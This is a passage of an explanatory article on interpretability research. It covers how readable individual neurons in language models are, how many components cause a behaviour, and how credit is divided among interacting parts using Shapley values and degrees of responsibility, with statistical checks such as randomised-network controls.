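Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more formally in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the others. They also had AI agents describe what each neuron does. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron with a simulation based on its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

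Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These contexts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This figure describes individual uses of neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one function. A neuron could add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another without adding both at once. Still, the three studies use different methods, and together they give good evidence that many neurons are readable.

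Whether neurons are readable is a separate question from whether only a few of them cause a behaviour. If a thousand investors each sold a company's shares for a clear reason, the fall in the price would still have a thousand causes. Factual recall seems similar, in that each fact usually depends on many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts. Shone and Dunlap describe the model as recalling facts through several interpretable paths. A researcher could therefore correctly explain every neuron on one path and still miss most of the cause.

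A part can also be important but hard to interpret. GPT-2 small does poorly at naming the recipient when researchers remove its first MLP, but that MLP contains 3,072 neurons, so knowing that it is necessary explains very little.

Sometimes a behaviour comes from a few readable neurons. In Goodfire's *Lion King* demonstration, removing 18 neurons changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". This may be such a case, though it concerns a single question. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that the output vectors of neurons they had selected could steer models about as well as trained methods. As with other steering results, this doesn't show how much the unsteered model relies on those neurons.

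### How many neurons does one token need?

Tigges and colleagues also tested how many neurons their *mixture-of-experts* model needs at once. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

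Such a small rise is impressive, but 320 neurons per layer is still a lot. In a 40-layer model, that is 12,800 neurons for one token, and the next token can need a different set.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest model has 36 times as many neurons, however, so the number it needed per token was about 20 times as high. The number also rose in the three other families of *dense* models, which have no separate experts:

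| Family | Model size (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase in parameters | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 100× | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 23× | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 7× | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 4× | 1.4× |

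In larger models, a behaviour therefore comes from a smaller share of the parts but a larger number of them. The number matters more to someone trying to list the causes of an output.

The 7.8% figure also excludes the shared expert in each layer, which is active for every token. Tigges and colleagues removed none of its neurons. Including them raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%, according to inneratom-ai. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

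The router may explain some of the selectivity of expert neurons. If it sends an expert only text about chemistry, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in chemistry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their selectivity in those models therefore came from how the tokens were sorted. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

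None of these counts measures how many neurons cause a particular behaviour. To keep the loss almost unchanged, a model has to preserve its whole prediction, including the topic, the style and the probabilities of thousands of words. The agreement test compares only two forms of a verb, which is one reason 200 neurons could be enough. A model that needs 286,000 neurons per token could still make many narrow choices with a few of them.

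Average loss can also hide damage to rare behaviours, because they make up so little of ordinary text. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed might matter for the unusual behaviour that a safety researcher wants to explain. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results depend on and suggests tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

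### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs give some idea of how much of an answer comes from the strongest causes. On an acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs of different sizes using a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
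| 236 | 0.87 |

The first 27 nodes each add about two percentage points to the score, while the last 99 add only four points in total, so there are some strong causes and many weak ones. The score measures influence within the graph, so it isn't directly comparable with faithfulness in the original model.

Even the full graph leaves some of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their more readable substitute, and the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because they excluded tokens that the original had predicted with high confidence. The correction that makes the two models match on a given prompt appears in the graph as *error nodes*, but the graph doesn't show where their values come from.

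Ameisen and colleagues report that, with their largest set of features for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and the other 39% to error nodes. The more lenient completeness score was 0.80. Neither score covers how attention patterns are formed, because the method holds them fixed. The graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to a particular token.

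The diagrams people usually see are even simpler. Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar features and left out some that are necessary but "boring", such as those that detect that a prompt is a maths problem. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain.

In their work on addition, the cause is distributed but made of readable parts. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku narrow down the answer's approximate size, while others work out its last digit. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. This could be compatible with the very small gap for arithmetic in Llama, even setting aside that the models differ, because a few connections between heads and MLPs may be enough to do arithmetic while many features share the work inside those MLPs.

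In their companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore not a random sample. A graph might fail because the behaviour has too many causes to summarise, but it might also fail because the features represent its causes badly or because the important step happened in attention.

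## How can credit be divided among many parts?

Testing parts one at a time can give two redundant heads 0% of the credit each, or two heads that are both required 100% each. A better division has to account for what the parts do together.

### Shapley values and interaction terms

The best-known rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. In a network, the players are the parts and the winnings are the score for some behaviour. Write *v*(*S*) for the score when only the parts in the set *S* are intact and the researcher has ablated or patched the others. Now imagine restoring the parts one at a time in a random order. A part's *Shapley value* is the average amount that it adds when its turn comes:

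φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)], summed over every set *S* that leaves out *i*

Here *N* is the number of parts and |*S*| is the number in *S*. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which uses the rule to divide a model's answer between the words of a question and the pieces of an image, lists four conditions that no other formula meets. The shares add up to the total, parts with identical roles get equal shares, a part that never changes the score gets nothing, and adding two scores together adds the shares. With two parts, there are only two possible orders:

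φ₁ = ½[*v*(1) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(12) − *v*(2)]

This is the average of the gain from restoring only part 1 and the loss from removing only part 1. The table applies it to three simple cases in which the score is 0 without either part and 1 with both:

| Case | Score with one part | Shapley value of each part | Interaction term | Degree of responsibility of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 1/2 |
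| Both parts are needed | 0 | 1/2 | +1 | 1 |
| The effects add up | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0 | Depends on the threshold |

Each part gets half the credit in all three cases. But an engineer who wanted to stop the behaviour could remove either part if both were needed, and would have to remove both if either was enough. The Shapley values don't distinguish these situations. The interaction term does, as it did for AND and OR gates. In the notation used here, it is:

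*I* = *v*(12) − *v*(1) − *v*(2) + *v*(none)

The Shapley value of part 1 equals *v*(1) − *v*(none) + ½*I*, which is the part's effect on its own plus half of the interaction. The equal split follows from the conditions Shapley chose, and no experiment on the network could confirm or refute it.

A Shapley value can conceal large effects that oppose each other. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's 26-head circuit for naming the recipient with the model's other 118 heads. Patching those 118 heads lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was patched too. Treated as one part, the 118 heads would have a Shapley value of about 0.18, which makes them look almost irrelevant because their helpful and harmful effects mostly cancel.

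Interactions between particular groups can also show which heads back up which others. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the name movers, the effect of head 2 of layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, so that head does act as a backup for them. Three other heads on the 2022 list of backups had about the same effect with or without the patch.

Exact Shapley values are practical for a handful of parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them to split one attention head's importance among its query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. These three inputs have only eight combinations. With more parts, researchers can sample combinations or consider only pairs. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses pairs to estimate Shapley values for all 704 heads of TinyLlama, a small language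 model, on school maths problems.

Ignoring interactions among more than two parts can give badly wrong answers. Suppose any one of three parts is enough to produce a score of 1. Each part's Shapley value is then 1/3. Measured from the fully ablated network, each part has an effect of 1 on its own and an interaction of −1 with each of the other two. Adding half of each interaction to the part's own effect gives 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, so all three parts appear to do nothing. This may be true of Dong's copying heads in the larger Pythia models, where the ability survived until three heads were removed together.

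### Degree of responsibility

A Shapley value divides a total, but a researcher may instead want to know how close the behaviour was to depending on a given part. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, built such a measure on the theory of actual causation:

Degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the part. A part that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. When two parts are both needed, the outcome already depends on each, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When either part is enough, a researcher must remove one before the outcome depends on the other, so *k* is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2.

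Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. These degrees are not shares of the credit, since they add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide, rather than 1.

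Degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest set of changes, which can hide large differences. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players. Changing players 1 and 3 together would alter the outcome, and so would changing 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but the Shapley value gives player 3 a share of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, because player 3 belongs to both pairs.

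Degree of responsibility also requires an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Suppose two parts of a network each add 0.5 to a score. If the behaviour counts as present at a score of 0.4 or more, either part is enough and each has a degree of 1/2. If the threshold is 0.9 for the same network, both parts are needed and each has a degree of 1.

### Can every effect be divided?

The biologist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), argued that when causes interact, there is no fact about how much of a particular result each one contributed. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can divide the credit by counting the bricks each one laid, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to divide it by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

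A Shapley value would credit each man with half of the wall. That may be a fair way to pay them, but it doesn't measure how much of the wall each man made. The same is true of the flash crash, if it needed both the large sell order and a fragile market. Giving each cause 50% keeps the total from adding up to 200%, but we learn nothing more about the crash from doing so.

Lewontin was writing about genes and environment. Biologists often avoid the problem by asking how much of the *variation* in a trait goes with variation in each cause, but he pointed out that the answer depends on the population. Suppose a score is the product of two parts, *A* × *B*. If *B* is nearly constant across the test prompts, almost all of the variation in the score will go with *A*, even though the score would be zero if *B* were zero. A different set of prompts could reverse the result. Likewise, the percentage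 of stock-price variance that economists credit to news would fall in a decade with less news, even if prices responded to each piece of news as before.

The philosopher Northcott later extended Lewontin's critique and proposed a different measure of causal strength. According to *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, Philip Kitcher defended both the distinction between genes and environment and the value of studying heritability against critics including Lewontin.

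To study interacting causes, Lewontin recommended recording the trait that results from every combination of genotype and environment, a table that biologists call the *norm of reaction*. The equivalent for a network is a table of its scores for every combination of intact and ablated parts. With two parts, the table has four numbers, and all the measures above can be calculated from them. With 12 parts, it has 4,096, which Yavuz could test in full. With GPT-2 small's 144 heads, it has about 2 × 10⁴³, so any practical method has to choose which combinations to try.

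### Patching sets and pinning witnesses

The *witness-integrated set effect*, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in *Slaying the Hydra*, averages over many combinations. Each measurement patches a set of parts *M* and holds some later parts *W*, called *witnesses*, at their original values so that they can't compensate. In the notation used earlier for patching, where *a* is the original prompt and *a′* the alternative, the loss is:

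*Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*), *W*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*), *W*(*a*))

The full measure is the average of this loss over random choices of *M* and *W*. Pinning reveals the effect of a part that has a backup, as freezing did earlier, and patching several parts together reveals overdetermined causes. The average therefore reflects both kinds of redundancy, but its size depends on how often each kind of combination is drawn, so it isn't a share of the total.

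Using witnesses reverses the ranking of two well-known groups of attention heads in GPT-2. Without witnesses, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the main name movers 0.14. With witnesses, the backup name movers scored 0.60 and the main name movers 1.16.

Averaging over enough random sets is slow in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also developed a learning algorithm, JuntaLearner:

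1. Give every attention head an adjustable number that sets how likely the algorithm is to select it.
2. Draw several sets of heads, patch each set, and measure how much of the behaviour is lost.
3. Adjust the numbers so that sets that cause larger losses become more likely.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets, then rank the heads by how strongly and consistently the adjustments favoured them.

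On Llama 3.1 8B, the sets shrink from 142 heads to 7. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads are patched together, and smaller sets help separate the heads that cause an effect from those that happened to be drawn with them.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues judged the resulting circuits by faithfulness and two further measures. *Kill* measures necessity, and *net* measures whether the damage is specific to the task:

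Kill = (intact score − score with the circuit patched) / (intact score − score with all heads patched)

Net = kill on the task, capped at 1 − average kill on other tasks, counting negative values as 0

A circuit with a kill of 0.9 on its own task and an average kill of 0.3 on other tasks has a net of 0.6. The cap matters because patching a circuit can do more damage than patching every head. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patching GPT-2's 26-head circuit lowered the score by 4.75, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68, so the circuit's kill would be 1.29 without the cap.

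The comparison covered five tasks in three models, and each measure was averaged over circuits of different sizes, with extra weight on small ones. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 for kill, 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.48 for net. Ranking heads by patching them one at a time scored 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47. Choosing the best setting for each task and measure raised JuntaLearner's scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, though choosing settings this way favours the method. Training on shrinking sets improved JuntaLearner's rankings compared with training on single heads, but the method had little advantage over patching heads one at a time on these tasks. JuntaLearner was much faster on the largest model, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97.

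Pinning witnesses did not reliably help either. Pinning all the eligible heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B it improved net but lowered the other two, and the standard settings for all three models pin nothing. Pinning could improve the ranking of GPT-2's name movers and still lower kill and faithfulness because the remaining heads recompute when those scores are measured. Both scores therefore favor heads whose removal does lasting damage, which are not necessarily the heads that contributed most in the intact model.

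### Searching for the most influential set

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the fixed-size set of components with the largest joint effect. In one example, a model continues "The technician told the customer that she". They patched in values from the same sentence with "he" and measured how much this changed the model's preference for a continuation that contradicts the gender stereotype.

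Their method starts by allowing partial patches. Each part *i* has a number *m*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes:

(1 − *m*ᵢ) × its ordinary output + *m*ᵢ × its output on the other prompt

Because these numbers can vary smoothly, the algorithm can use gradients to adjust all of them at once. A penalty gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1, and the search stops when few enough remain above 0.5. On one gender-bias test in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, the results were:

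| Method | Joint effect of 10% of heads | Joint effect of 40% of heads | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the heads with the largest separate effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Add the best remaining head at each step | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 |
| Gradient search | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

The gradient search nearly matched the slow step-by-step method in less than a two-hundredth of the time. But it isn't guaranteed to find the best set, doesn't show whether a very different set would do almost as well, and doesn't divide the credit among the members. When Yan and colleagues ran it on both heads and individual MLP neurons, it selected almost only neurons. They had to treat each layer's neurons as a single part to get a mixture, so the choice of units again affected the answer.

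### Adversarial ablation

A small set of parts can reproduce a behaviour when all the other parts are removed, yet fail when only some of them are. This happens when two of the other parts cancel each other out and only one of them is removed.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require an explanation to hold for every such combination. They split a model's weight matrices into many simple pieces and train a second network to predict which pieces matter for each token. The model should then give almost the same output when any combination of the other pieces is removed, fully or partly. Testing every combination is impossible, so they test random ones and also search for those that change the output most.

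The requirement rules out some explanations that pass weaker tests. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training example, each built to reproduce the right output when used alone. Together these pieces would match all of the model's outputs without explaining how it works. This explanation would fail if some unused pieces were left in place, because they would interfere with the answer.

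Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. A 20-step search for damaging combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces moved the model's predictions from the original by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no change. A 320-step search moved them by 40.2, so some combinations still changed the output drastically. The researchers want more robustness than this but don't yet know how much. They don't want complete robustness, because a thorough search can exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice.

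Adversarial ablation protects against hidden cancellation, but even a perfectly robust explanation can omit a cause when the behaviour is overdetermined. If either of two parts is enough to produce the behaviour, an explanation can list one and leave out the other as unimportant. It still passes the test because the behaviour occurs with or without the omitted part.

### When a ranked list is misleading

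The methods differ in what they report as well as in what they cost:

| Method | Result | Cost for *n* parts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | A share for each part | 2ⁿ combinations | Whether parts are interchangeable or jointly required |
| Pair interactions | One number for each pair | About *n*²/2 combinations | Effects that involve three or more parts |
| Degree of responsibility | One number for each part | A search for the smallest set of changes | Graded effects, and how many such sets include the part |
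| JuntaLearner | A ranking | A fixed amount of training | Which of the top parts can replace each other |
| Multi-component tracing | One set | A gradient search | Other sets that work as well |
| Adversarial ablation | A list of pieces for each token | Training a full decomposition | Interchangeable parts |

A part's importance, and so its rank, can depend on the test used. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored single heads in GPT-2, head 9 of layer 9 came first, adding 2.58 to the score. When they removed single heads, it came twelfth, lowering the score by 0.29. The nine heads that detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one did by restoration. These heads do little unless later heads can use their signal. Both rankings are accurate, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of the circuit.

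The parts that rank highest individually may also fail to work together. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this in a model of the fly's visual system with 604 connections, few enough to measure the effect of every one. Reproducing the model's response to motion on most test clips took a median of 320 connections, even when they were ranked by their true individual effects. Much smaller sets seemed to work when the removed connections were set to their average for the same clip. But most of those sets contained no path from the light sensors to the output, so the averages must have supplied information about the response.

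Adding more of the top-ranked parts can reduce the effect. On the same gender-bias test in Llama-3.2-1B, Yan and colleagues got an effect of 0.450 from the top 10% of heads and 0.366 from the top 40%. Their gradient search found a different 40% of heads with an effect of 2.449.

A ranked list of parts is most trustworthy when their effects are roughly additive, but this has to be tested on the parts at the top of the list. Gong and colleagues found that the effects of a random set of GPT-2 heads were close to additive. But removing the three name movers and eight backups together lowered the score by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67).

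## What checks should a causal claim about a network pass?

Ranking the parts of a network by their effects always puts some part first, even if no part matters much more than the others. To credit the top part with a behaviour, a researcher needs to know what the same method would have reported if that part had no special role. Event studies face a similar problem, and their standards have natural counterparts for networks:

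| Event study | Network | Do interpretability researchers propose this check? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the date without looking at the price | Fix the hypothesis and the score before searching for parts | Yes |
| Subtract the return that the market predicts | Subtract the damage from removing random parts of the same size | Yes |
| Look for other news on the same day | Look for other parts that change along with the tested one | Partly, as a search for backups |
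| Run the method on placebo dates | Run the method on a randomised network | Yes |
| Study many firms on different dates | Use many prompts and held-out tasks | Yes |
| Divide a price drop among pieces of news | State what share of the effect the part explains | Yes, but they have no agreed measure |

The checks come from the interpretability literature, which borrowed from statistics, psychology and neuroscience. The comparison with event studies is only an analogy and does not come from that literature. The analogy is weakest for confounding news, because a researcher who ablates part of a network at least knows what they changed.

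### Fixing the claim before the search

A single head can appear to be the cause of a behaviour if researchers try several behaviours, scores and sets of prompts, then report only the combination in which that head stands out. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that researchers can't quietly weaken a claim that fails.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the conclusion can depend on such choices. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance, then searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that names the recipient, using 15,840 combinations of search method, ablation, score and other settings, all taken from published software. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were responsible and how large the circuit was.

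Two of these statements, picked at random, disagreed 73% of the time. On Mahale's scale, 49% of the circuits were "distributed" and 38% were "sparse", so a researcher could have reached either conclusion about the same behaviour without doing anything unusual. If researchers agreed on a single score in advance, 59% of pairs would still disagree.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which depends on a cut-off. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and asked only whether they lay mostly in early, middle or late layers, the statements still conflicted 27% of the time. The study covers one model and one task, and it treats all the settings as equally good, though some may be better. Fixing the settings in advance stops a researcher from choosing the most flattering result, but the chosen settings may still be wrong.

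### Subtracting the effect of random parts

Li and Subramani subtract the damage from removing their matched random sets in much the same way that an event study subtracts the market's movement:

Necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, 60% with the random set removed, and 30% with the circuit removed. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 50 points, but removing the random set lowers it by 20, so only 30 points of the drop are specific to the circuit. The circuit's necessity is 30/80, or about 38%.

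A poorly matched baseline can reverse the conclusion. Mahale also generated statements from random sets of connections. At first these seemed more consistent than the statements from real circuits, because 68% of the random pairs disagreed, compared with 73% of the real ones. But a random set of more than 1,000 connections touches every head and MLP in the model, so all such sets produce the same statement. Among sets of equal size, statements from real circuits disagreed 27% of the time, and those from random sets disagreed 42% of the time.

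### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea that a small circuit carries out a task into formal tests. Three of them are strict:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round.
- *Independence*: without the circuit, the scores of the rest of the model have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
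- *Minimality*: every connection in the circuit matters more than connections on a random path that the researchers add to it.

They tested six circuits from earlier research. Two were in networks that researchers had built from a known program, and these passed all three tests. The four from trained models did less well:

| Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
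| Completing the documentation of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming the recipient | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both circuits that passed a test were in toy transformers. The last two were in GPT-2 small and contained many unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the recipient circuit and about half from the circuit for years with little loss of faithfulness.

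The circuits did much better on looser tests that compared them with random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. For all four tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. These circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, though none is a complete and minimal account of its task.

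Passing a strict test can also be weak evidence. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no difference, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference. Treating a pass as proof that no difference exists is similar to the mistake courts make when they treat a statistically insignificant price drop as proof that a fraud had no effect.

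Later work has tried to give firmer guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that works with any circuit search and guarantees that the result is stable under limited changes to the dataset. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, worked out how many trials a researcher needs to establish a claim such as "some set of at most three heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts":

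Average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / *D*\*

Here α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, and *D*\* is the information each trial gives for telling the network apart from the nearest network in which the claim is false. Suppose α is 5% and only one set of heads passes the 90% threshold. The minimum is about 180 trials if that set succeeds on 95% of prompts, and about 5,200 if it succeeds on 91%.

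Researchers who run 100 prompts and read off the result can easily be wrong. For false claims close to the threshold, He and colleagues found that this approach gave a false positive 38% of the time. They then registered 223 claims about circuits in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, predicted how much testing each would need, and established 220 of them. The amount of testing needed fell within the predicted range about nine times in ten.

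These guarantees mean that a small set of heads is enough under a particular intervention, though another set may be enough too. They apply only to the network tested. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. A single head was enough to carry the answer to a task in one run, but the smallest set they found in another had five heads. Both networks were at least 97% accurate, so whether a behaviour has a concentrated cause can depend partly on chance during training.

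### Other parts that change too

Changing one part of a network can also change others, including its backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models distinguish living from non-living things, checks for backups. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, while removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. A second search, run on the network with the circuit removed, found no strong replacement. This check is useful, but the second search could miss any redundant parts that the first one missed.

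Random parts are also a poor control for a signal that hardly varies between prompts, as with Yavuz's neurons for capital cities.

### Dead salmons and randomised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

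*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its demonstration ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an early language model, with its weights set at random. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing.

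Correcting for the number of tests deals with the correlations. The probe is a harder case, because even random layers pass on some information about which words are in the sentence. The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network:

*p* = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomised copies)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or just under 5%. The paper applied this test to a trained BERT with 100 randomised copies. Every layer predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomised copies. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies at predicting parts of speech, such as noun and verb.

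The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the starting vectors. The test measures what the trained layers add to that information. A layer that fails the test may still add something, especially for sentiment, where the later layers showed a clear upward trend compared with the randomised copies.

Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature and then used the description to judge where the feature was active. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained model. However, features in the random copies tended to respond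 to one or a few particular tokens, while the later layers of the trained model had features that responded to a wider range.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They kept some of its values at or near their random starting points during training. These versions scored about as well as ordinary autoencoders on how interpretable their features were (0.87 versus 0.90) and on making targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 versus 0.72). A successful targeted change is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

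Methods that test causes by patching can also fail. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) matched an algorithm for naming the recipient to language models with random weights. Patching changed the output as the algorithm predicted 100% of the time. Their method allowed very complicated mappings between the algorithm's steps and the activations, and they prove that such mappings can fit any algorithm to any network under fairly weak assumptions. Restricting the method to linear mappings avoids the problem, so a randomised control matters most when the method is flexible.

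The control also has to keep the ordinary structure of the data. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve equations from physics, whose solutions vary smoothly in space. Shuffling the data points would destroy this smoothness and make every smooth concept look significant. The paper instead ran its whole analysis on untrained networks and on networks trained to solve other equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded 95% of the results from these control networks.

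Randomised networks are less useful for checking a circuit's faithfulness, because they usually can't do the task and so have no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. Random parts of the trained network are often a better comparison.

### Many prompts and the share explained

An average over many prompts can hide differences between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that standard circuit searches average each connection's score over all the examples and return one circuit. This relies on an untested assumption that the model uses a single mechanism for the whole task.

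Any quirk in a template affects every prompt built from it, so new prompts and tasks are a stronger test of a causal claim. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish how well an explanation fits the data it was based on from how well it predicts data not yet available. They count such predictive success among the most important reasons to prefer one explanation to another. Li and Subramani followed this principle by finding their circuits on 1,000 examples and measuring accuracy on 200 others.

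Even a reliable effect may be a small part of the total. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, suggests that statisticians could define the "variance explained" by a circuit, like R² in a regression. This would make it much harder to present a minor contributor as the main cause. But an explanation can account for much of the variance and still identify the wrong parts. On artificial data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance while recovering only 7% to 9% of the true features.

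### Overdetermination as the deeper problem

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the sample of prompts or the random seed, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
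- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: for example, a probe shows that information is present, and the researcher claims that the network computes it.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Standard statistics can address the estimation error, and randomised networks can address much of the mismatch. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deeper problem.

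The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation *e* is then:

*L*(*e*) = average over the questions *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* predicts)

*D* measures how far apart the two answers are. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, more data on the same questions won't separate them, and the researcher should report all of them.

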